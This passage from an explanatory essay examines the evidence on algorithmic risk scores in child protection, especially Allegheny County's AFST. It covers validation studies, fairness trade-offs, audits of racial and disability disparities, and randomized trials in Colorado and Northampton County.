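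For Version 2, Allegheny County DHS also counted only hospital visits that followed a referral, and compared referrals with a high-risk flag to all the others. The odds of a later injury were 1.73 times as high for the flagged group, and the odds of an injury from abuse were 1.46 times as high. The association remains when only later visits are counted, but it is modest. These ratios are much smaller than the 17-fold gap for assaults, partly because this analysis compares the flagged quarter of referrals with the rest, while the earlier table compares the top of the scale with the bottom.

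The county used cancer as a control. Danger at home shouldn't cause cancer, so a link between the score and cancer would suggest that high-scoring children simply use the hospital more or are in worse health. For all children together, the odds ratio was 1.23, too uncertain to distinguish from no link at all. The results differed by race:

| Odds ratio, flagged against not flagged (95% interval) | Black children | Other children |
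|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) |
| Cancer | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

For children who weren't Black, the flag was associated with cancer, the control, about as strongly as with abuse injuries, so the control fails in the group where the tool looks most accurate. For Black children the control works, but the flag is only weakly associated with abuse injuries. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), a summary from the developers' own research group, the tool is especially sensitive to the risk facing White children, whom the system may be failing to protect. The results could equally mean that a high score is weaker evidence of danger when the child is Black.

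Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, that the agency probably intervenes in the families it considers high-risk, which affects later outcomes. The bias could run in either direction. If the help works, it prevents injuries among high-scoring children and hides part of the danger the score detected. If caseworkers make sure that children see a doctor, the records will include hospital visits that other families would have skipped.

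The scores also have a real but slight association with deaths. In Version 2, each extra point on the 20-point scale was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, counting only those more than 50 days after the referral. The scores therefore rise with harm that the agency doesn't define, so the critics' claim that they track only official habits is too strong. The hospital study does not show how much of a family's score reflects danger and how much reflects past attention, and it offers no evidence about whether an investigation would help.

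### Two tests from 2020

Doubts about child protection scores also draw on the broader question of how well anyone can predict what will happen to a family. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and children and visited the families' homes. The organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. They withheld the outcomes for the other half and used them to score valid predictions from 160 teams.

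The organisers measured success with R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model using only four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well and beat many of the entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so better techniques were unlikely to help much. Salganik and colleagues concluded that the results should worry policymakers who use predictive models in child protection.

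That inference has limits, some of which they acknowledge. None of the six outcomes was a removal, and the data came from surveys, while the AFST uses official records and predicts only two years ahead. R² also tends to be low for yes-or-no events, even when a model ranks people usefully. The county's published figures imply an R² of about 0.13 for the AFST's high-risk flag alone, which is better than the challenge's results for eviction but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The challenge bears more directly on whether complicated models are worth their cost, and it gives agencies a good reason to test a simple one first.

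The second test used real child protection records. What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, spent 18 months building models with four councils. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, such as whether a child would be on a protection plan or in care within a set number of months. The team built several versions of the models, some of which used text from social workers' reports. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six in ten of their flags were wrong.

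*Machine learning in children's services* (CYP Now, 2021) reports results for 24 models, none of which reached the average precision of 0.65 that the researchers had set in advance as a pass mark. Average precision summarises the share of flags that are correct as one works down the ranked list. Ten models had AUCs above 0.65, but the researchers considered that easy to achieve, because the outcomes affected only 2 to 17 percent of cases and a model can get a good AUC largely by recognising the many children who aren't at risk.

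The study's results are somewhat less bleak than the common reading that prediction fails in children's services. Because the outcomes are so uncommon, a flag that is right four times in ten is well above chance. The AFST's high-risk flag, which is right 48 percent of the time, would also fall short of 65 percent. The English models were much worse at finding children, catching about a fifth of cases, compared with 54 percent for the AFST's flag. Each was trained on less data, using three to seven years of one council's records, while the Colorado developers had roughly 500,000 child-referrals. According to CYP Now, more cases might have improved just over half of the models. Michael Sanders, who led the centre, told Community Care that it was now up to anyone who says the technique works to publish how well their models perform.

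### Models that read case notes

In the English pilots, adding the text of caseworkers' notes improved some models' predictions and made others worse, although a database of past referrals leaves out most of what the notes contain. Sanders suspected that changes in practice and staff turnover alter how social workers write, so that patterns in old notes stop applying.

Moon and colleagues (2024) compared caseworkers' notes with questionnaires as ways to predict which of 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest would get their children back. A model based on a standard questionnaire about parents' attitudes was 86.4 percent accurate, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the families who did not reunite. A model using the topics in the notes identified 35.7 percent. Randomly labeling one family in five "not reunited" would have identified about 20 percent, and a coin toss about 50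 percent. The samples were small, with 145 families in the questionnaire data. Even so, the model using the notes missed most of the families who did not reunite, although the notes covered each case to its end.

Language models can follow the meaning of a case note, which topic counts capture only crudely. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested one at a large Canadian child welfare agency. They used Llama 3.1, an open model that they could run locally, because the notes were too sensitive to send to an outside company. The agency suspected that it was keeping some families' cases open too long and wanted to track their progress. The model could identify notes that recorded progress towards the goals in a family's service plan. It failed on cases that depended on professional judgement, where caseworkers most wanted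 help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026, so newer models may succeed on these cases.

*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) then turned the same kind of reading into a risk score. The model classified 37,201 notes about 583 Toronto families by whether each documented progress, and a family's score was the share of notes that didn't. This score avoids using removal as a label but relies on another proxy, what caseworkers wrote down, and they may not record all of a family's progress.

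The paper's main argument is that greater accuracy can widen the gap between groups when an agency can serve only a few families. Suppose the average risk in one group is half a standard deviation above the average in another, and the agency selects only cases two standard deviations above the lower group's average. A perfect ranking selects people from the higher-risk group about 2.9 times as often. If the score has a correlation of only 0.5 with true risk, the ratio falls to about 1.8, because chance puts more of the other group over the line. In general the ratio D grows roughly as

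D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

where *t* is the threshold, ρ is how faithfully the score ranks people, and Δ is the gap between the groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha found the expected pattern in simulations, in American breast cancer data and, more noisily, in the Toronto families.

The mathematics is sound, but a wider ratio isn't always worse. If the higher-risk group really does need more help, a more accurate ranking helps direct support to the people who need it. The wider ratio is troubling when the gap comes from how officials recorded the two groups, because a more accurate model then reproduces that distortion more closely. The test on real data is also limited because it used noisier versions of existing scores, not a better model.

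### Checklists, simple rules and screeners

An agency that rejects a model still has to choose families somehow, so a useful test compares the model with the alternatives. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared their first model with several simple rules on the same Allegheny referrals. For each rule, they had the model select as many referrals as the rule did, then counted how many in each group led to foster care within two years.

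| Simple rule | Share of referrals it selects | Removals among them | Removals if the model selects as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional with a duty to report made the referral | 42% | 12% | 20% |
| Two or more referrals involving the family in the past year | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| A child under seven, and a referral in the past year | 13% | 14% | 31% |

The model's selections led to removals at about twice the rate of the rules' selections. The comparison is fair within limits, but it favours the model because the developers trained it to predict removals, while the rules are rough guesses at who needs attention.

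The comparison with Structured Decision Making, the points checklist, is weaker. In Allegheny, 36 percent of the children in the model's "very high" tier went into care, compared with 13 percent of the children in the checklist's equivalent tier in California. But the California children were followed for 18 months rather than two years, and their overall removal rate was 5 percent, compared with 9 percent in Allegheny. The developers called the result an optimistic view. A proper test would score the same families with both tools.

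Selective labels also complicate comparisons between a model and screeners, because the screeners' decisions helped determine which children were removed. Deaths and near-deaths are less affected by this problem, and the developers reported the screeners' decisions and the model's scores for the 21 children who died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral. Screeners had sent 11 of the 21 (52 percent) for investigation, compared with 48 percent of all the referrals they had discretion over. The developers could calculate scores for 18 of the children, and half of those scores were 15 or higher, a range that covers the top 30 percent of children's records. On these figures, screeners did hardly better than chance and the model did a little better. But the count leaves out any child whom an investigation saved, which makes the screeners look worse than they were, and the model's advantage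 would have disappeared if the outcome had been different for two or three of the children.

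## Do the scores treat groups of families differently?

Of the Black children the AFST had scored by the end of 2017, 47 percent were in its high range (15 to 20), compared with 39 percent of the white children. Ten percent of the Black children and 18 percent of the white children were in the low range (1 to 9). These figures come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), which describes Black children's scores as "slightly higher" and attributes the gap to the link between race and many of the underlying records. Civil rights groups see discrimination in gaps like this one. The county and these groups disagree partly about the facts and partly about what it would mean for a score to treat groups equally.

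### Three measures of equal treatment

The simplest measure is equal flagging rates, which means the software flags the same share of families in each group. This matters to people whose neighbours all seem to have been investigated, because a visit from an investigator is a burden whether or not there was a good reason for it. But equal rates don't account for how much danger children are in. If children in one group are in serious danger more often, an agency can equalise the rates only by passing over some of them or by visiting families in the other group whom it would otherwise leave alone.

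Calibration matters to a family that scores 18 because the screener will treat it like any other family with that score, even if an 18 corresponds to a lower risk in its group than in others. At a single threshold, the corresponding test is whether flags have the same precision in each group, meaning that the same share of flagged families have the predicted outcome.

Error rate balance requires the software to flag the same share of each group among families who never had a child removed (the false positive rate), and to miss the same share of each group among families who did (the false negative rate). Parents who look after their children properly have most reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is their chance of a needless flag, and a child in danger has more reason to care about the chance of being missed.

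### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups. Suppose a share *p* of a group's families will have a child removed. The tool correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision, or PPV (positive predictive value), is the share of flags that are right, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by the share of families without a removal, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

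FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first term can differ, and it rises with the base rate. In this example both rates are 0.4 in each group:

| Per 1,000 families | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a removal | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 180 |
| Families without a removal | 900 | 800 |
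| False positive rate | 10% | 22.5% |
| Share of all families flagged | 15% | 30% |

Among families that will never have a child removed, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A, although flags are equally reliable in both groups. An agency could lower this rate to 10 percent for group B by flagging fewer of its families. If precision stayed at 0.4, the tool would then catch only 53 of the group's 200 removals instead of 120. Group B, which has more children in difficulty, would get less of whatever protection an investigation offers.

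Alexandra Chouldechova, who later studied the AFST with its developers, set out this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Instead of equal error rates, they required the two groups to have the same average score among families with a removal, and the same average score among families without one.

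In the proof, a calibrated model's estimated probabilities for a group add up to the group's number of removals, so they total 100 in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose families with a removal average 0.4 in both groups. They account for 40 of group A's 100 and 80 of group B's 200. That leaves 60 for the 900 families without a removal in group A, an average of about 0.07, and 120 for the 800 in group B, an average of 0.15. The groups can have matching averages both for families with a removal and for families without one only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can't give two groups the same average score, a version of equal flagging rates, when their base rates differ.

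*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The higher-rate group has more false positives and fewer false negatives at every shared threshold. A separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but officials then treat the same score differently depending on the group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a calibrated model can satisfy one equal-error condition, such as equal false negative rates, but that any method of doing so performs no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

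The mathematics doesn't determine which measure an agency should give up. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose callers report another 800 families from group B over trivial matters, and the software flags none of them. The group's false positive rate falls from 22.5 to 11.25 percent, though the software treats the original families as before. Excessive reporting of a group can therefore make a tool look fairer to that group.

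Even so, a blameless parent in group B faced more than twice the risk of a needless flag, and the equal precision of the flags did not reduce that risk. In the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), Chouldechova considered balanced error rates desirable for some uses, but warned that balance between two groups overall can still hide gaps between them within smaller subgroups, such as people with similar criminal records.

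### An outside audit of the Allegheny tool

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) is the most detailed outside analysis of the AFST's design. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, wrote it with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit. The county gave them anonymised referral records from 2010 to 2014, the model's weights and three months of live data from early 2021. They studied the weights in use in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1, although the developers date Version 3 to July 2019.

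The first objection concerns the household score. When each child had a separate score, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates, though not the lowest and highest. When the software applied the highest child's score to the whole household, the scores of Black and non-Black households differed more. Under the county's high-risk protocol, the tool would have labelled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of others. On referrals that listed five or more people, the figures were 47.4 and 30 percent. Larger families don't explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

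They also objected to what they call "ever-in" variables, which record whether anyone on the referral has ever had contact with a public system. A parent cannot change such a record, however old it is.

| Someone on the referral has ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Had a record of eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

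The researchers then retrained the model without some of these variables. Its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737 when they removed the juvenile probation records, and by the same amount when they removed the "ever-in" variables instead. They concluded that accuracy could not justify including the variables, and that the developers had presented a policy choice as a technical one.

That argument is persuasive, but the same experiment suggests that removing variables achieves little. Without the "ever-in" variables, the racial gap for referrals with five or more people shrank only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points and accuracy barely changed, evidently because other variables contain much of the same information. Removing the probation records helped the affected families more, cutting the share of them labelled high-risk by over 10 percent.

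The 33 and 20 percent figures can't by themselves show that the tool makes more mistakes about Black families. If Black households' removal rate were 1.65 times as high, the tool would flag them 1.65 times as often even if its precision and false negative rate were the same in both groups. The researchers' comparisons across groups are stronger evidence against the tool. They measure how often a child from one group who was later removed ranks above a child from the other group who wasn't, and they suggested significantly worse performance for Black people. But these comparisons still use removal as the measure of truth, which the researchers reject, and the researchers say their figures shouldn't decide whether the tool is fair.

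The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. A county spokesman later declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services did not cite the audit in its April 2024 summary of research, but said the tool was narrowing racial gaps in screening. That claim concerns the decisions of screeners, who often override the tool, whereas the audit examined the tool's recommendations.

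The county did respond to earlier criticism in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), which drew on research at Carnegie Mellon University. NCJA's digest of the story, *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, reports that the tool's scores suggested investigating nearly a third of Black children's cases and under 21 percent of white children's. The county said several points in the article were inaccurate, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers also objected to how it described their work. The figures are still close to the ACLU's, which count households rather than children.

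### Poverty and disability

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) recounts Virginia Eubanks's argument, from her book *Automating Inequality*, that such tools oversample the poor. Poverty can raise a score in two ways. It can make a home more dangerous, for instance when parents can't pay for heating or childcare. It also brings families into contact with the public agencies whose records the model uses. Because the model learns from those records alone, it can't separate these effects.

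The county replies that claiming benefits doesn't automatically count against a family. According to its 2019 answers, receiving benefits such as food assistance went with a lower score for 45 percent of families in the first version, compared with similar families who didn't receive them. This answers the claim that the tool penalises everyone on welfare, but Eubanks's broader point still stands because the comparison is between families whose other records are similar. The neighbourhood's poverty rate, a jail record and earlier referrals also tend to go with poverty, and they still raise the score.

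Disability raises a similar problem. The version that the ACLU researchers studied used three variables from public behavioural health records: whether the child named as the victim had such a record, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how long ago a parent with a record had last used the services. The diagnoses in these records can count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal law against disability discrimination. The researchers compared people in the data who matched on every variable except the perpetrator's behavioural health record, and found that those with the record scored between zero and three points higher. Three points would move a child from 15 to 18, which can trigger the high-risk protocol.

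The county told AP that disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such variables measure what people can't change instead of what they do. She said disabled people are over-represented in the child welfare system, yet no evidence shows that they harm their children at higher rates. If she is right, a diagnosis would predict removal partly because the officials who decide on removals are prejudiced, so the county's statement could be true and still be a poor defence. Some illnesses affect a parent's ability to keep a baby safe, but the perpetrator variable records only that someone once used a service, and a parent who seeks treatment is usually doing the right thing.

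According to the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, the same developers used criminal history and postcodes in their Pittsburgh model but left them out of their Los Angeles model because of community concerns about racial bias. The Los Angeles model does use the children's special education and mental health records.

The AP story centres on Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a couple with developmental disabilities who live near Pittsburgh. When their baby daughter refused her bottles and grew lethargic, they took her to hospital on their doctor's advice. Child welfare officials accused them of neglect and placed her in foster care, where she remained more than a year later. The couple suspect that the AFST singled them out, but the county won't tell them the score or say whether there was one. The score may not have mattered, because the county's 2019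 answers describe a rule requiring field screening for referred families with a child under four, and the couple believe hospital staff had reported their daughter as dehydrated and malnourished.

Their lawyer filed a federal civil rights complaint in October 2022. The following January, the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that federal civil rights lawyers had been asking about the tool's effect on disabled people. The county said it hadn't heard from the department. By March, AP was reporting an investigation into whether the tool discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups, and the county would no longer discuss the matter.

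The department does not appear to have published any conclusion about the tool since. In a separate case, the Justice Department found that Arizona's child welfare agency had discriminated against disabled parents. In one instance, the agency delayed returning a child to a mother with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder because of stereotypes about her disabilities rather than anything specific she had done. A case against the AFST on similar grounds would have to show that a treatment record can raise a family's score without any evidence about how the parent behaves.

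### Different danger or different treatment?

Black children in the United States are twice as likely as white children to spend time in foster care. One explanation is that they face more danger at home, largely because more of their families are poor. Child Welfare Monitor's *Torn apart* calls it a myth that the gap is caused by racial bias rather than different levels of maltreatment. On this view, a tool that flags Black families more often is detecting need, and flagging Black and white families at equal rates would leave some Black children without protection.

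The rival explanation is that teachers, doctors and caseworkers report and investigate Black families more readily for the same conduct. The Marshall Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers criminal justice, analysed child welfare data from eight states and found that mothers of Black newborns were more likely than mothers of white newborns to be referred to the police over alleged drug use in pregnancy (Castellano, 2026, *Moms of Black babies more likely to be flagged to police*). CBS News (2026) puts the number of cases involving Black families at 14,000 and says that the unverified allegations often begin with unreliable hospital drug tests. The difference in referrals doesn't by itself prove bias, since it doesn't show how many mothers in each group had used drugs, but it does show how an unconfirmed suspicion can become an official record.

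Both explanations can be partly true. British researchers make this point in *Paradoxical evidence on ethnic inequities in child welfare*. They welcome the move away from a "simplistic bias vs need approach" and call for better data on how social and economic conditions affect demand for services.

To separate bias from need, researchers must compare Black and white children who would be equally likely to suffer maltreatment if they stayed at home. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to hotline screeners and investigators. Because strict and lenient investigators see similar families, outcomes for the children whom lenient investigators leave at home help researchers estimate, separately for each race,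 how much maltreatment would occur if every child stayed at home.

Among more than 200,000 allegations, those about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than those about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of this unwarranted disparity and investigators for the rest. In a follow-up, *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) also found higher placement rates for Black children in national data after allowing for maltreatment potential. Its weaker assumptions give a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

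Baron and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the view that need explains the whole gap, and they weaken the case for training a model to predict removals. Suppose Black and white children have the same potential for maltreatment, but officials remove 10 percent of the white children and 15.5 percent of the Black children. A model that predicts removals correctly will give Black children estimates 55 percent higher on average. It will also pass a calibration test, because the test checks the scores against the same removals. The county says a court order makes removal "reasonably independent" of its child welfare system. Baron and colleagues did not study the AFST, but their results suggest that a court order is a weak safeguard if investigators have already treated the two groups differently.

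In the same study, the disparity was concentrated among children who would face maltreatment if left at home. Baron and colleagues suggest that white children in such homes may be placed in foster care too rarely, which they call "under-placement". If so, a fairer system might remove more white children, either instead of removing fewer Black children or as well. The AFST's developers made a similar suggestion when they found that high scores were more closely linked to injuries treated in hospital among children who weren't Black. Critics can reply that this conclusion assumes foster care is better for these children than staying at home with help.

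The estimates depend on imperfect records of maltreatment and race. Maltreatment usually enters the data only after somebody reports it, so if people report Black families more readily, the records overstate the danger to Black children and the true disparity is probably larger than 55 percent. Officials also sometimes record race wrongly, and Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) developed methods to measure how much such errors affect the results in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*. The ACLU researchers' results also depend on how race was recorded, because they followed the county in counting a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral as Black.

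### Why leaving race out doesn't settle it

The AFST leaves race out, but the county concedes that "race is still a factor" through correlated variables. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) found the same problem in a simpler tool, a risk checklist that child protection workers use in Queensland, Australia. Most of the checklist's items predicted a child's race better than they predicted further child protection involvement. The checklist failed both of the study's tests of racial equity and produced many false positives for Indigenous children.

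Removing race can make a model less accurate for each group. Suppose people report Black families over smaller matters, so that among families with an earlier referral, serious harm follows in 10 of every 100 Black families and 20 of every 100 white families. If the two groups are the same size, a model that can't use race will estimate 15 percent for both, which is too high for Black families and too low for white ones. A model that includes race could estimate each group's risk correctly.

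That remedy works only if the training label records harm. When the label is removal, a model that includes race can learn how much more readily officials remove Black children and raise those children's scores accordingly. Including race would have raised the Black share of the AFST's mandatory group, so leaving it out was probably the better choice there. Agencies still need to record race so that the scores can be checked for racial differences.

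## Do the tools improve decisions about children?

A score can rank families accurately without improving decisions. Screeners may ignore it, may already know what it summarises, or may use it to investigate more families without protecting more children. To find out whether a score improves decisions, researchers have to compare similar families whose cases staff decided with and without it. They have done this by random assignment in at least three American agencies. Elsewhere they have compared the years before and after a tool was introduced, morning meetings with afternoon ones, and children just above a threshold with children just below it.

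### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. When a household first came before a screening team, software randomly assigned whether the team could open its score. For the other households, the same screen showed no score. Repeat reports were common, with an average of 2.2 referrals per child during the trial, and a household kept its assignment each time.

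Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool in a different agency at about the same time. They randomized use of the score by day and team, so a family without a score at its first referral could have one at the next. According to Grimon and Mills, this design and the disruption from the pandemic left the trial too weak to measure effects on children. The trial found slightly shorter meetings and some change in investigation rates.

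Most evaluations judge a tool by the agency's own later actions. Grimon and Mills instead used records of admissions and emergency visits from hospitals across the state, which neither the agency nor the tool's developers helped create. Before the analysis, they specified six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. They counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigator may send a child for overdue treatment.

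| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

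The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the declines meets that threshold on its own. Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The score may therefore have made no difference to injuries.

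Grimon and Mills also averaged the six measures into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the gap in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't. They had specified the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results. The weakest result was for a simple count of separate visits, which fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100).

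The most striking result is that the score cut the share of children with the worst records by 60 percent (p = 0.004), or by roughly 20 children. About 1.5 percent of children in the control group had such records, defined as the worst 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index. Grimon and Mills hadn't specified this comparison in advance, and researchers who examine many parts of a distribution will sometimes find a large effect by chance. Grimon and Mills used the same 20 children to estimate that the tool saved the public at least $1.25 million. It cost about $280,000 to build and run for two years.

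Two checks support the main finding. The tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to open it for 11 percent of the children in the score group, and those children fared much like the control group. The score also had no significant effect on total hospital use, so the drop in harm probably didn't happen because parents stopped seeking care. A registered check on cancer admissions found no effect either, but it had too few cases to be very informative.

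### How the same number of visits could prevent more harm

Teams with the score and teams without it each investigated about 30 percent of families. Teams with the score were also no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. In both groups, a child's chance of being investigated was almost unrelated to the score, partly because many high-scoring families had been investigated recently.

The teams seem instead to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Among children whom teams screened out, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score. The lottery had made the groups with and without the score alike at the start, and investigators visited none of the screened-out children, so Grimon and Mills infer that teams with the score left safer children unvisited. This result is only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on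 about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it didn't.

Better selection of children to visit can't reduce total harm unless the visits help. On the published figures, children who weren't visited account for more than four-fifths of the overall fall in harm. If teams shifted investigations towards riskier children, harm should have risen among those investigated, but the same figures imply that it didn't. Either the visits prevented at least as much harm as the added risk would have caused, or chance explains part of the result. The trial can't settle this, because Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not the visits.

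Evidence that visits can help comes from the AFST's high-risk protocol, which by default sends referrals above a set score to investigation. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the threshold with children just below it. These children are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the default. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care, with similar results across race, sex and age. The investigation itself seemed to explain the improvement, rather than removal or a parent's arrest.

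A parent under investigation might avoid taking a bruised child to hospital, which would make injuries look rarer than they were. The rise in preventive care counts against that explanation, since frightened parents would presumably avoid all doctors. The comparison covers only two months and only children near the threshold. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey also found that investigations made parents more likely to go to jail. They take this as a sign that investigators uncover crime in the home, but jailing a parent can also harm a family in ways that injury counts don't measure.

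### Group differences, and the score on its own

The Colorado sample included 170 Black children, about 4 percent of the total. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When they could see it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. That is a very large change, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

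The gaps in the harm index between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer children all shrank by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data. The trial therefore provides some reassurance that the score didn't widen gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but weak evidence that it narrowed them. The trial offers little guidance for a county where half the referrals involve a Black child.

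Grimon and Mills couldn't test what would happen if the score alone chose whom to investigate, because state law requires a visit for some allegations and forbids it for others. They estimated the result from the control group instead, supposing that the agency investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores:

| | The score would send an investigator | The score would not |
|---|---|---|
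| Team sent an investigator | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have fared no worse without the visit |
| Team did not | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit | Use the actual outcome |

The top-right assumption favours the score, because some of those children presumably benefited from the visits they got. Grimon and Mills then tried a range of values for that benefit. At realistic values, teams using the score did slightly better than the score alone, though the difference was well within the range of chance. They conclude that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but their estimates of harm support only the weaker claim that automation would probably not have done better than teams using the score.

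Their finding on who would be investigated rests on fewer assumptions, since it depends only on which children have the highest scores. The score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it, but harm in those groups would not have fallen further than it did when teams used the score. Workers seem to have discounted some of what raised these children's scores. In contrast, seeing the score seems to have reduced the workers' own tendency to investigate Black children more often.

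### More placements in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Their trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For a random set of cases, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records.

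Giving supervisors access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. Unlike these supervisors, the Colorado teams did not concentrate on the cases that the model ranked highest.

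The lottery shows that the score caused the extra placements, but not whether the children needed them. Some may have been in danger that a busy supervisor would have overlooked, while others may have been separated from their parents for months because the score made an ordinary case look alarming. Grimon and Mills's trial can't answer this question because it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

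The fall in later referrals is a good but ambiguous sign. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that a neighbour or teacher might report, so extra placements would reduce referrals even if some of those placements were unnecessary. Services tend to increase referrals because they bring families into contact with more people who must report suspicions. Referrals also do not always change by the same amount as injuries. In Colorado, injury admissions fell by 21 percent, but new referrals fell by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

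Extra placements also make it harder to check a model that predicts removal, as the AFST does. If supervisors place more high-scoring children because of their scores, removal will follow high scores more often, and the model will look more accurate. A new version trained on those records will then learn from decisions the old one influenced. An agency could limit this problem by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, as the trial did, and checking the model on those cases.

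### Before and after in Allegheny County

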